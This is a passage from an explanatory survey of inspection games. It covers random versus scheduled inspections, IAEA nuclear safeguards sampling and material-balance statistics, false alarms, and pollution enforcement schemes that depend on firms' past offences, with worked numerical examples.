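With three periods and one inspection, allowing a second violation lowers the game's value from −1/2 to −3/4 and raises the probability of a violation in the first period from 1/4 to 5/12. If the second violation is worth 5 instead of 1, the value falls to −7/4. In all three cases, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4.

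This is useful because an inspector who skipped a period doesn't know whether a violation took place in it, and the best plan is the same either way. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward, so it fails if small and large thefts carry the same penalty.

As in the two-period game, dropping the zero-sum assumption changes the inspector's payoff and how often the inspectee violates, but not the inspection plan. If the inspector also commits to the plan, the inspectee does not violate until the inspections run out, then violates in each remaining period, up to k times.

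The inspector's best strategy also depends on what happens after a violator is caught. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis study a polluter who may dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day and can continue after being caught. Legal disposal costs 1/2 per load, while a caught dumper loses 1. With 20 loads, 20 days and one inspection, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game, with equivalent payoffs, that probability is 1/21.

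If the dumper can continue after being caught, only that day's penalty deters, so the chance of inspection has to reach 1/2. If a catch ends the dumping, the dumper also risks all the later profits, and a much lower chance is enough. Ending the dumping after a catch cuts the dumper's expected profit over the 20 days from about 18 times the saving from one illegal load to about 9 times, without any extra inspections.

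### Random or regular dates

In the games described so far, an inspection can detect only a violation committed in the same period. But many inspections examine something that lasts, such as the condition of an aircraft, so they may reveal neglect from months earlier. Inspections on known dates can therefore also deter violations, and the question is whether they cost more than random ones.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality switches between high and low at random times. Effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections reveal the current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. If the regulator commits to an inspection schedule and T is the time until the next inspection, the firm keeps up its effort if, at every moment,

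E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ k(r + λ)/λ.

Here E is the average over possible inspection dates, r is the rate at which both sides discount the future, λ measures how quickly quality can change, and k is the cost of effort. A distant inspection gives the firm little incentive to exert effort today, because the firm discounts the future and because quality may change before the inspection.

Suppose r = 0.1, λ = 0.9 and k = 0.45 per year, so that the right-hand side is 0.5. Random inspections at a constant rate of one a year keep the left-hand side at 0.5. If the regulator instead inspects on the same date every year, the left-hand side drops to 0.37 just after each visit, because the next one is a full year away, and the firm slackens. To prevent this with fixed dates, the regulator would have to inspect about every eight months, 44% more often than under the random schedule. Fixed dates require more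 inspections because they make the firm's incentive stronger than necessary as each date approaches.

Random inspection at a constant rate is therefore best when the regulator cares only about incentives. Regular reviews are best when it mainly wants information, for example to steer pupils towards better schools, because a visit soon after the last one reveals little new. A regulator who wants both may do best to hold no inspections for a while after each visit, then inspect with some probability on a set date, and after that inspect at random at a constant rate. Varas and colleagues find that, when information has value, fixed dates are better if inspections are cheap and random dates are better if inspections or effort are expensive.

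Where only incentives matter, the choice between random and fixed inspection dates depends on how steeply each side discounts a future inspection. In the example, the firm discounts it at a rate of r + λ = 1 and the regulator at 0.1. A random schedule includes some very early inspections, which add a lot to the firm's incentive but little to the regulator's discounted cost. If the regulator's discount rate exceeds r + λ, fixed dates cost less.

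Good records can remove the advantage of random dates. If an inspection reveals every past violation and discount rates are equal, fixed dates can deter violations at the same cost as random ones. Random dates are again better if a violation might end the relationship before the next inspection, as when a bank's hidden risks bring it down, because the violator then worries less about distant inspections. Fixed dates are better if honest work would end the relationship sooner, as when a funded inventor makes a breakthrough. Someone who neglects the work then expects the relationship to last longer, and so has more to fear from a distant inspection.

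Later models also differ on whether monitoring should be random or regular. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022), an employer chooses what kind of evidence to collect and when. The best monitoring for sustaining effort produces rare bad news at random times, followed by immediate dismissal. Over time, the news becomes more precise and less frequent. By contrast, *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle 2021) finds that regular inspections achieve maximum compliance when inspectees are also expected to report their own lapses. The inspector suspends inspections while an inspectee admits to being out of compliance.

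Varas and colleagues cite a study of workplace safety in the United States in which injury rates fell by 9.4% at randomly inspected companies compared with uninspected ones. This suggests that random inspections work, but the study did not compare them with inspections on fixed dates, so it doesn't show which work better.

### Keeping to the plan when nobody cheats

An inspector may be tempted to skip an announced visit even if the visit costs nothing. Suppose that in the two-period game the inspectee complies in the first period, but the random draw calls for an inspection. Carrying it out uses up the only inspection and gives the inspector a payoff of −1, while skipping it gives 0. But an inspectee who expects the inspector to skip the visit will violate in the first period.

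When visits are costly, skipping one also saves money. In the ticket-check section's example, where a visit costs 2, the inspector loses 0.82 per period by committing to p = 0.41 and 4 in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the inspectee notices a skipped visit and both sides return to the mixed equilibrium permanently. The inspector saves 2 now but loses an extra 3.18 in every later period. With a discount factor δ, skipping is worthwhile only if 2 > 3.18·δ/(1 − δ). This requires δ to be below about 0.39, so even a fairly impatient inspector would keep to the plan.

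The weakness of this argument is that the inspectee may not notice skipped inspections. If the chance of a visit is 41%, a period without one doesn't prove that the inspector skipped it, and five such periods in a row would occur by chance 7% of the time. The inspectee would notice a missed fixed date at once, so the threat of losing its trust works better with regular inspections. Varas and colleagues point out that a regulator with many firms can commit to random inspections by visiting a set share of them in each period. The law can also impose a schedule, as in the United States, where an aircraft needs a yearly inspection to fly legally.

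A test ban offers fewer such safeguards, because there may be only one state to inspect. The inspector would need a random draw that both sides could verify afterwards, so that a skipped visit would be detected. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reports that various international safeguards systems do notify inspectees of their procedures. This makes it realistic to assume, as leadership models do, that inspectors announce their procedures, but it's weaker evidence that they would keep paying for visits that find nothing.

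Inspectors may also want to inspect for reassurance, which Finkelstein counts among the purposes of inspection, along with detection and deterrence. If confirming the other side's compliance is worth more to the inspector than a visit costs, the inspector will want to go even without a commitment. But an inspector who goes mainly for reassurance has less reason to be unpredictable, and may choose regular dates even where random ones would provide the same deterrence at lower cost.

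## Nuclear safeguards, missed violations and false alarms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects largely for reassurance. Each year it publishes its conclusions about states' promises to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. For the 2024 statement, it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In Dresher's game, an inspection always finds a violation committed in the same period. IAEA inspectors, however, measure only part of the material, with imperfect instruments, so they can miss a diversion (the removal of material for use in a weapon) or suspect one that never happened.

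### How inspectors check declared material

Inspectors start from the state's declaration. Plant operators record how much uranium and plutonium they hold, receive and ship, and the state reports these figures to the agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and the records with the material. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They rely on seals and cameras between visits.

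The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, distinguishes material in item form, such as fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powders, liquids and gases. If a plant handles only items, the count should match the books exactly. Bulk material never quite matches, because every measurement is slightly off and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. For bulk material, the operator therefore strikes a balance, usually once a year:

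material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 390 kg and finds 106 kg at the end. It can't account for 4 kg. The gap might be due to measurement error or diversion.

A state that diverts nuclear material can hide the diversion in two ways. It can falsify its records so that a container holds less than the records show. Inspectors check for this by measuring a sample of containers, and will find the shortfall only if the sample includes that container. Alternatively, the state can keep accurate records and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for, hoping that inspectors will blame measurement error. Inspectors check for such losses by testing the material balance statistically.

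### Goals for quantity, time and detection

The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The agency bases its deadlines on conversion times, which are how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components if it already had working plants for doing so. The timeliness goals below, from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, are the target times for detecting the sudden diversion of a significant quantity.

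| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

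The agency still uses these goals. According to the IAEA (2025), it reminded Iran in July 2025 of its one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. It may accept longer times in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

Meeting the goal for plutonium metal may not give timely warning, because a state could finish the weapon components in 10 days, while monthly checks might not reveal the loss for another three weeks. The agency has also missed its goals at times. FDD (2017), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met its quantity goal at 88% of 276 facilities with weapon-usable material, and its timeliness goals at 85%.

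The agency aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90% when it samples, depending on how closely it wants to check the material. If an inspection is certain, 20% satisfies the simple deterrence condition when the state would lose at least five times as much from exposure as it would gain from the diversion. At 90%, a loss slightly larger than the gain is enough. The agency sets these levels without estimating the loss or the gain.

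### The chance of finding a falsified item

Suppose a store holds N containers, of which r are falsified, and an inspector picks n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − r, n) of them contain no falsified container. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore

1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n).

With N = 100, r = 5 and n = 20, the chance of missing all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

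so the chance of picking at least one is about 68%. The first falsified container has an 80 in 100 chance of falling among the 80 that the inspector leaves alone, the second then has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on.

If only a small share of the containers is falsified, the chance of missing all of them is close to (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to 1 − d and solving for n gives the agency's formula for the sample size:

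n = N·(1 − (1 − d)^(1/r)), rounded up.

Here r is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. If each holds 1.6 kg of plutonium, r = 8/1.6 = 5.

The sample size therefore depends heavily on the choice of significant quantity. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If 1 kg of plutonium were enough for a weapon, a state would need to empty only one container, and a sample of 20 would have a 20% chance of including it, instead of 68%.

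| Desired detection probability | Containers to check if r = 5 | Containers to check if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 20 |
| 50% | 13 | 50 |
| 90% | 37 | 90 |

The formula works for any stock of countable items, including AI chips in a data centre. It assumes that the inspector recognizes every falsified item in the sample. If the inspector recognizes each one with probability 0.8, the chance of detection in the example falls from 68% to 59%.

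### When the measurements are uncertain

A state could also get 8 kg by taking 80 g from each of the 100 containers instead of emptying five. Every container in the sample would then be short, but only by 5%, which the inspector's instrument may not be accurate enough to detect.

The inspector's chance of detecting the shortfall depends on whether the measurement errors are independent. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 5% and the errors are independent, they largely cancel out over 20 containers, and a test with a 1% false alarm rate detects the shortfall with a probability of about 98%. If a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every time, 20 measurements are no better than one, and the probability is about 9%. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods, using quick checks to find empty containers and a few precise measurements to find small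 shortfalls.

The material balance raises the same problem for a whole plant. Let σ be the standard deviation of the material unaccounted for when nothing is missing. The IAEA expects σ to be 1% of the material in the balance at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. For a plant that handles 400 kg a year, σ is therefore 4 kg, so the missing 4 kg in the earlier example is unremarkable. The inspector has to choose a threshold above which a gap counts as suspicious. With a lower threshold, the inspector detects more diversions but also accuses more honest operators.

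Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the state diverts 8 kg over the year. The chance of an alarm is then:

| Plutonium handled per year | σ | Detection probability with 1% false alarms | Detection probability with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 95% | 99% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 37% | 64% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 9% | 26% |

The same 8 kg is easy to detect in a small plant but very hard to detect in a large one. More frequent balances help because less material passes through the plant between them. Seals and cameras also help because they would show someone removing the material. The agency also adds up the unexplained amounts over several years, because a patient operator could keep each year's loss below the threshold.

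### Finding the best test without knowing the payoffs

In their 2002 survey, Avenhaus and colleagues show that an inspector can choose a test without most of the political information that seems necessary, such as how much a state wants a bomb and how much other states fear one. They treat inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing, in which a statistician checks whether data fit the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. In an inspection, the inspectee rather than nature determines whether that hypothesis is true, and can also manipulate the data.

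They first fix the false alarm probability α. An inspectee who complies then fares the same under every test, and the choice of test affects only the detection probability d, which the inspector wants to maximize and a violator wants to minimize. This part of the problem is therefore a zero-sum game over d, whatever the violator's gain, the penalty or the harm to the inspector. The violator chooses the diversion that is hardest to detect, and the inspector chooses the test most likely to detect it.

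The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the test most likely to detect a given diversion for a given false alarm probability α. For each possible measurement, the inspector calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that measurement if there was a diversion divided by its probability if there was none. The test raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold, which the inspector sets so that false alarms occur with probability α. Treating a measurement as suspicious increases both the chance of detection and the chance of a false alarm, so the inspector should first choose the measurements that add the most detection per false alarm.

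In the plutonium example, the likelihood ratio rises with the amount unaccounted for, so the best test is to raise an alarm when that amount exceeds a threshold. The inspector doesn't need to know whether the state would take 8 kg or 12 kg.

The inspector does need the payoffs to choose α and to judge whether the test will deter a violation. The foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book makes a similar distinction for inspections over time. If a state will certainly cheat, the best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, but a model of deterrence needs political ones. Separating the design of the test from the payoffs also requires every successful diversion to be equally valuable. If the hardest diversion to detect yields material that is less useful for a weapon, the violator has to weigh the lower risk of detection against the less useful material,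 and the inspector needs to know how the violator makes that trade-off.

### False alarms and the deterrence condition

Suppose an alarm brings the penalty F whether or not it is justified. An inspectee who complies then loses p·α·F on average, and one who violates expects g − p·d·F. Complying is worth at least as much when −p·α·F ≥ g − p·d·F, which rearranges to

p·(d − α)·F ≥ g.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that complies can also be penalized. The deterrent effect of an inspection therefore depends on d − α, the probability of detecting a violation minus the probability of a false alarm. With a gain from violating of g = 10, a penalty of F = 50 and d = 0.8, the inspection probability p must be at least 0.25 to deter violations if there are no false alarms. If α = 0.1, the required p rises to 10/(50 × 0.7), or about 0.29.

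This condition also shows which false alarm probability deters best. For the plant that handles 400 kg of plutonium a year, with the same g and F:

| False alarm probability α | Detection probability d | d − α | Required inspection probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 16% | 84% | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 93% | 0.63 | 0.32 |

An inspector interested only in deterrence would choose an α of about 16%. According to its glossary, the IAEA uses small values of α to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. The glossary gives 1% as an example, down from a usual limit of 5% in the 2001 edition. If each of 3,000 checks involved one independent test and nobody cheated, an α of 16% would produce 480 false alarms a year, compared with 30 at 1%. States that comply would also be reluctant to accept such a system. In the plant that handles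 800 kg, however, an α of 1% can't deter cheating even if inspection is certain, because d − α is only 0.08 and the condition requires at least 0.2.

Investigating alarms before punishing anyone reduces this conflict. If an investigation always finds the truth and imposes a burden e on an innocent inspectee, the condition becomes p·(d·F − α·e) ≥ g. With e = 5 in the first example, the required p is 0.253, barely more than without false alarms. The agency likewise treats a significant discrepancy as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. But an investigation may need the suspected state's cooperation, and an innocent state may be unable to explain a gap that arose by chance. When inspections continue, as they do for polluters, a false alarm may also lead to stricter treatment later.

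### The delay before detection

A test that eventually finds a diversion may still find it too late. Diamond's model, from the literature on machine failures, treats the time between a violation and its detection as the inspector's loss. The game lasts one year and ends with an inspection that finds any violation. The inspector can make one additional inspection during the year. The inspectee doesn't see this inspection and chooses when to start violating.

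If the additional inspection always takes place at mid-year, a violator can start right after either inspection and go undetected for six months. A random date is better. Measure time in years, and let h(t) be the probability density of an inspection at time t. A violator who waits a moment longer, dt, gives up dt of undetected activity. But if the inspection happens in that moment, which has probability h(t)·dt, the violator has avoided it and is safe for the remaining 1 − t. The violator is indifferent about when to start if these effects balance:

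h(t)·(1 − t) = 1.

The inspection's probability density therefore rises during the year as 1/(1 − t), until the total probability reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, about seven and a half months in. The average delay is 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, add misses and false alarms. Both sides can tell afterwards whether an alarm was false, so nobody is punished by mistake. A false alarm does harm in another way, by revealing that the inspector has used the only inspection. The inspectee then starts violating immediately. Their solution gives these average delays:

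| Detection probability d | False alarm probability α | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.4 months |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 months |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5.4 months |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 5.5 months |

In this model, missed violations do far more harm than false alarms. This result depends on assuming that investigations clear the innocent and that the inspectee always violates, choosing only when. The model measures how much harm a violation does, not whether inspection deters it.

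The loss also grows steadily with the delay, which suits Rothenstein and Zamir's own example of sewage flowing into a river. For a bomb, the loss jumps once the state has finished the weapon, so Avenhaus and Krieger treat models with a critical deadline separately from those that minimize the delay. Diamond's solution minimizes the delay, but under it a state that starts on the first day of the year has only a 29% chance of discovery within three months. Even with perfect instruments, inspectors have to come at least every three months to be certain of finding a diversion within that time, so the agency bases the frequency of inspections on its timeliness goals.

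### Dividing inspectors among sites

An inspector with several sites to cover can visit all of them briefly or a few thoroughly. Suppose two stores each hold 100 containers, a state would falsify five containers in one of them, and inspectors have time to check 40. If they check 20 in each store, the chance of picking at least one falsified container is 68%, whichever store the state cheats in. If they secretly toss a coin to choose one store and check 40 containers there, the chance is 93% if the state cheats in that store and zero if it cheats in the other, an average of 46%. Spreading the checks is better because the detection function is concave, meaning each additional check in a store adds less to the chance of detection than the one before.

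Other inspections detect little until the team has spent several days installing equipment. Suppose five days at a site give a detection probability of 10% and ten days give 70%. With ten days for two sites, an even split gives 10% at each, while spending all ten at a randomly chosen site gives an average of 35%. Concentrating the days is better here because the function is convex, meaning that later days add more than earlier ones. The function can also be convex at first and concave later, as when set-up is followed by sampling. In that case, the inspector should find the number of days at a site that gives the highest detection probability per day. If there are too few days to spend that many at every site, the inspector should spend that many at each site visited and choose the sites at random.

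These results assume that the sites are equally attractive to a violator. If they aren't, deterrence requires p·d·F ≥ g at each site separately, so a site that offers twice the gain needs twice the chance of detection. Concentration also works only if the state can't learn which site the inspectors have chosen in time to cheat at the other.

A state can also hide missing material by borrowing the same amount from another site before the inspectors arrive. If the inspectors visit the sites one after the other, they count the borrowed material twice. The agency responds by inspecting several sites at almost the same time or by making random, short-notice visits to fuel plants.

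### Undeclared sites in Iraq and North Korea

The discussion so far covers only sites that the inspector knows about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium while the agency was checking the material Iraq had declared. At the undeclared sites, the inspection probability p was zero. More samples and better instruments at the declared sites could not have raised it, and may have made secret sites more attractive by comparison.

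In North Korea, checks on a declared plant provided a warning. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples didn't match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. When the agency asked in 1993 to inspect two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The agency could neither resolve the inconsistency nor impose a penalty.

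In 1993, the agency began a reform programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some measures, such as wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material during inspections, needed no new legal powers. Others required states to accept an additional protocol, based on a model adopted in 1997, that gives the agency more information and access to more places. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force by June 2025. Since the protocol is voluntary, a state planning a secret site has a reason not to accept it.

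Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards into three concepts. The first dealt with individual facilities. From about 2000, integrated safeguards combined the old measures with those of the protocol, and the State-level concept of 2004 extended the analysis to a country's nuclear activities as a whole. The IAEA (2014) argued that this approach would let it concentrate on technical objectives instead of checking mechanically, though accountancy would remain at the core.

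Under integrated safeguards, the agency can reduce checks at some declared facilities once it concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This saves effort, but if the conclusion is wrong, the agency has both missed a secret site and relaxed its checks on the declared material that might supply it.

The agency now analyses the paths by which each state could acquire material for a weapon. For example, a state could divert spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and produce plutonium metal at an undeclared site. Detecting any step can expose the whole path. If each of the three steps had an independent 30% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one would be 66%. The agency sets higher detection goals for paths that a state could complete quickly, especially within two years, and for paths involving the most sensitive materials or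 processes. By June 2025, it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell.

None of this helps when a state keeps inspectors out. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that Iran still admitted inspectors to facilities untouched by the June 2025 military attacks, but withheld other reports and access required by its safeguards agreement. Where inspectors have no access, the one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium means little in practice.

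## Pollution control and inspections that depend on past offences

Environmental agencies deal with the same factories for decades, so they can base how they treat a firm this year on what they found last year. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington used this to explain why American firms mostly complied with pollution rules even though agencies seldom inspected them and rarely fined the violators they found. Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 a year, inspectors visit in one year out of ten, and the fine is 50. Violating saves the firm 10 a year and costs it an average of 5 in fines, so by the simple deterrence condition it should violate every year.

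A higher fine would restore deterrence, but agencies often can't impose one. Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, note that many American states cap fines for environmental violations, for example at $5,000 a day. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, adds that some large companies limit what they can be made to pay by putting their riskiest operations into subsidiaries with few assets. Higher fines also give firms more reason to hire lawyers. William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said four out of five of his decisions ended up in court.

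Poor data may explain part of the puzzle, since agencies usually count a factory as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the federal government's auditor, that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Another early study found that 65% of industrial sources broke the limits, but were in violation only 11% of the time. Whether firms mostly complied therefore depends partly on whether one counts the factories that broke the limits or the time they spent in violation.

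### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's model, the agency puts each firm in a lenient or a strict group and moves it between them based on inspection results. The numbers below come from Cason and Gangadharan's later experiment.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection probability | p₁ = 0.2 | p₂ = 0.5 |
| Fine for a violation | F₁ = 50 | F₂ = 300 |
| Inspector finds a violation | Firm moves to the strict group | Firm stays |
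| Inspector finds compliance | Firm stays | Firm moves to the lenient group with probability u |
| No inspection | Firm stays | Firm stays |

The gain g from a violation is the compliance cost the firm avoids. If g = 200, a firm in the lenient group violates, because the expected fine there is only 10. In the strict group the expected fine is 150, still less than 200. But only a firm that complies can leave the strict group, and the prospect of leaving can make compliance worthwhile.

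Let D be the long-run cost of starting a period in the strict group instead of the lenient one, for a firm that violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one. In the current period, the strict group costs the firm g instead of p₁·F₁. The difference carries over to the next period unless the firm would have dropped out of the lenient group, with probability p₁, or gets out of the strict one, with probability p₂·u. So

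D = g − p₁·F₁ + δ·(1 − p₁ − p₂·u)·D.

With δ = 0.9 and u = 0.9, D is 190/0.685, or about 277. A firm in the strict group complies if

p₂·F₂ + δ·p₂·u·D ≥ g.

The first term is the expected fine and the second is the value of a chance to leave the strict group. In the example they are 150 and 112, so the firm complies even though compliance costs more than the expected fine. Economists call this effect leverage. With these numbers, an expected fine of 150 deters violations in the strict group for any compliance cost up to about 352. If u is only 0.1, the firm has little chance of leaving the group, and the limit falls to about 172.

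Oddly, under this scheme the firms with good records are the ones that break the rules. A firm with a compliance cost of 200 spends about 31% of its time in the strict group and complies only then. Firms with very low costs always comply and firms with very high costs never do. The model therefore explains partial compliance better than nearly full compliance. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that dividing firms into groups has no advantage if the agency wants every firm to comply all the time. A firm that always complies is no worse off in the strict group, so the expected fine in the lenient group must be enough to deter it from violating.

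The idea of basing inspections on past offences came from work on income tax. According to *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017), Landsberger and Meilijson (1982) first proposed auditing people at different rates depending on their records. Greenberg (1984) added a third group, whose members are audited in every period and can never leave. If taxpayers are extremely patient, even a tiny risk of ending up in this group outweighs the gain from cheating once, so an agency with a very small budget can make violations as rare as it likes.

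Friesen found a way to run two groups with fewer inspections. In Harrington's scheme, the agency has to inspect firms in the lenient group to move violators out of it. But firms in that group violate anyway, so the agency can pick which ones to move at random, without inspecting them. Suppose the maximum fine is 300, compliance costs 200, δ is 0.9, and the agency wants each firm to comply a third of the time on average. There is no fine in the lenient group, which makes leaving the strict group as attractive as possible.

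| Scheme | Inspection probability, lenient group | Inspection probability, strict group | Average inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of firms permanently in the strict group | 0 | 0.67 | 22% |
| Harrington's rules, with the best choice of u | 0.05 | 0.40 | 17% |
| Random transfer to the strict group | 0 | 0.31 | 10% |

The lottery halves the number of inspections compared with the fixed groups, but it may be hard to defend in public, because the agency never checks the lenient group and picks firms for strict treatment regardless of their past behaviour. It also can't achieve high compliance rates, and it doesn't work when compliance costs are high relative to the maximum fine.

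These calculations assume that the agency knows what compliance costs each firm. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold if firms differ and the agency can't observe their costs. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers another explanation for the puzzle, in which the agency may prosecute few violations because it tolerates some in return for more compliance elsewhere.

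### When a caught firm loses its good standing

Firms in Harrington's model can always earn their way back into the lenient group. Suppose instead that a caught firm permanently loses something valuable, such as a permit or an important customer. Let W be the value of being in good standing at the start of a period, and suppose for now that any alarm, true or false, leads to both the fine and the loss of standing.

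A firm that complies faces an alarm with probability p·α. From the current decision onwards it can expect

−p·α·F + δ·(1 − p·α)·W.

A firm that violates once and then complies can expect

g − p·d·F + δ·(1 − p·d)·W.

Complying is worth at least as much when

p·(d − α)·(F + δW) ≥ g.

This is the one-shot condition with false alarms, except that the firm now risks losing δW as well as F. W is multiplied by the discount factor δ because the firm loses its standing from the next period onwards.

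Let p = 0.1, d = 0.8, F = 50 and g = 10, and suppose that good standing is worth 5 a period. The expected loss from the fine alone is 4, which is less than the gain of 10 from a violation. If there are no false alarms, a firm that complies keeps its standing forever, so W = 5/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.95, W is 100 and the expected loss from a violation is 0.08 × (50 + 95) = 11.6, so the firm complies. With δ = 0.9, W is 50 and the expected loss is 7.6, so the firm violates. The firm is indifferent at δ = 0.9375.

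False alarms reduce W because a firm that complies can also lose its standing. Such a firm receives 5 a period, pays p·α·F in undeserved fines on average, and remains in good standing with probability 1 − p·α. Therefore

W = (5 − p·α·F) / (1 − δ·(1 − p·α)).

| Discount factor δ | False alarm probability α | Value of good standing W | Expected loss from a violation | Does it deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
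| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 11.6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 50 | 7.6 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 76 | 8.5 | No |

Deterrence fails in the last row because W falls. Lowering d − α from 0.8 to 0.7 would not be enough on its own, since 0.07 × 145 is still 10.15. An honest firm has a 1% chance of wrongful expulsion in each period, or 39% over 50 periods, so it has less reason to protect its standing.

The agency could inspect more often, but that also produces more false alarms. To deter violations, p has to rise to about 0.12, compared with 0.09 without false alarms. Adding a second, independent test of the same kind and punishing a firm only when both raise an alarm doesn't solve the problem either. The false alarm probability falls to 0.01, but the detection probability falls to 0.64 and the expected loss is still only 9.0. An investigation that always established the truth, at no cost to the firm, would restore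 the expected loss to its original 11.6.

Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes classify compliant firms as violators, every firm eventually ends up in Greenberg's third group, and the agency has to inspect all of them in every period. Harrington's scheme is less vulnerable to these errors because it lets firms out again. In *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, Harford (1991) allows measurement errors to affect both the fines and the moves between two groups, and still finds a benefit from basing enforcement on past results. Heyes notes that a firm with low costs may cut its pollution below the legal limit to make a wrongful penalty less likely.

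### Deterrence that outlasts a conviction

A penalty can also affect firms that weren't caught. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by US paper mills and estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds over the following year. One additional inspection had a comparatively small effect, and they detected no effect from sanctions that cost the mill no money.

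The criminologist Lawrence Sherman used the term "residual deterrence" for a drop in offending that continues after intensive enforcement ends. This effect is hard to explain with the simple inspection game, where a regulator has no reason to keep inspecting once firms stop offending.

Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, attribute the temporary drop in offending after a conviction to the cost of starting inspections. A regulator that turns to a new industry has to hire specialists, study the market and perhaps buy equipment. In their model, one regulator faces a different firm in each period. The regulator gains from convictions, pays for each inspection, and pays an extra start-up cost whenever it resumes inspecting after a break. Firms see only convictions. After a conviction, they know that the regulator was inspecting and expect it to continue for a while, because restarting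 later would mean paying the start-up cost again. As time passes without another conviction, they increasingly believe that the regulator has stopped, and offending returns to its usual level.

A higher start-up cost lengthens the quiet spell after a conviction, but it also raises the usual level of offending, because the regulator needs a better chance of a conviction before it will start. When the regulator can inspect very frequently, the second effect is stronger, so a lower start-up cost reduces offending in the long run. A long quiet spell after a conviction may therefore be a sign that an agency is slow to act rather than effective.

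In an earlier version of the paper, where all firms gain equally from offending, Dilmé and Garrett (2015) show that a higher penalty can increase offending in the long run. As in Tsebelis's game, the regulator responds to a higher penalty by inspecting less, until firms are again indifferent between offending and complying. Offending therefore follows the same pattern after each conviction as it did under the lower penalty, but fewer inspections lead to fewer convictions, and so to fewer quiet spells.

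Suppose g = 10, F = 50 and δ = 0.95. Inspections always detect an offence, each inspection costs the regulator 2, and a conviction is worth 20. The start-up cost is 10, and stopping is free. After a conviction, no firm offends for four periods. The chance of an offence is 15% in the fifth period and 24% in every later period until the next conviction.

| Penalty F | Inspection probability | Average time between convictions | Long-run offence rate |
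|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 25 periods | 19.7% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 46 periods | 21.6% |

The increase is small and wouldn't appear at first. If the regulator announced the doubling without warning, firms would stop offending for several periods, as they do after a conviction. The result depends on the regulator having nothing else to inspect. Dilmé and Garrett expect a higher penalty to increase deterrence if the regulator always inspects some industry and only chooses which one, because the total amount of inspection then stays the same.

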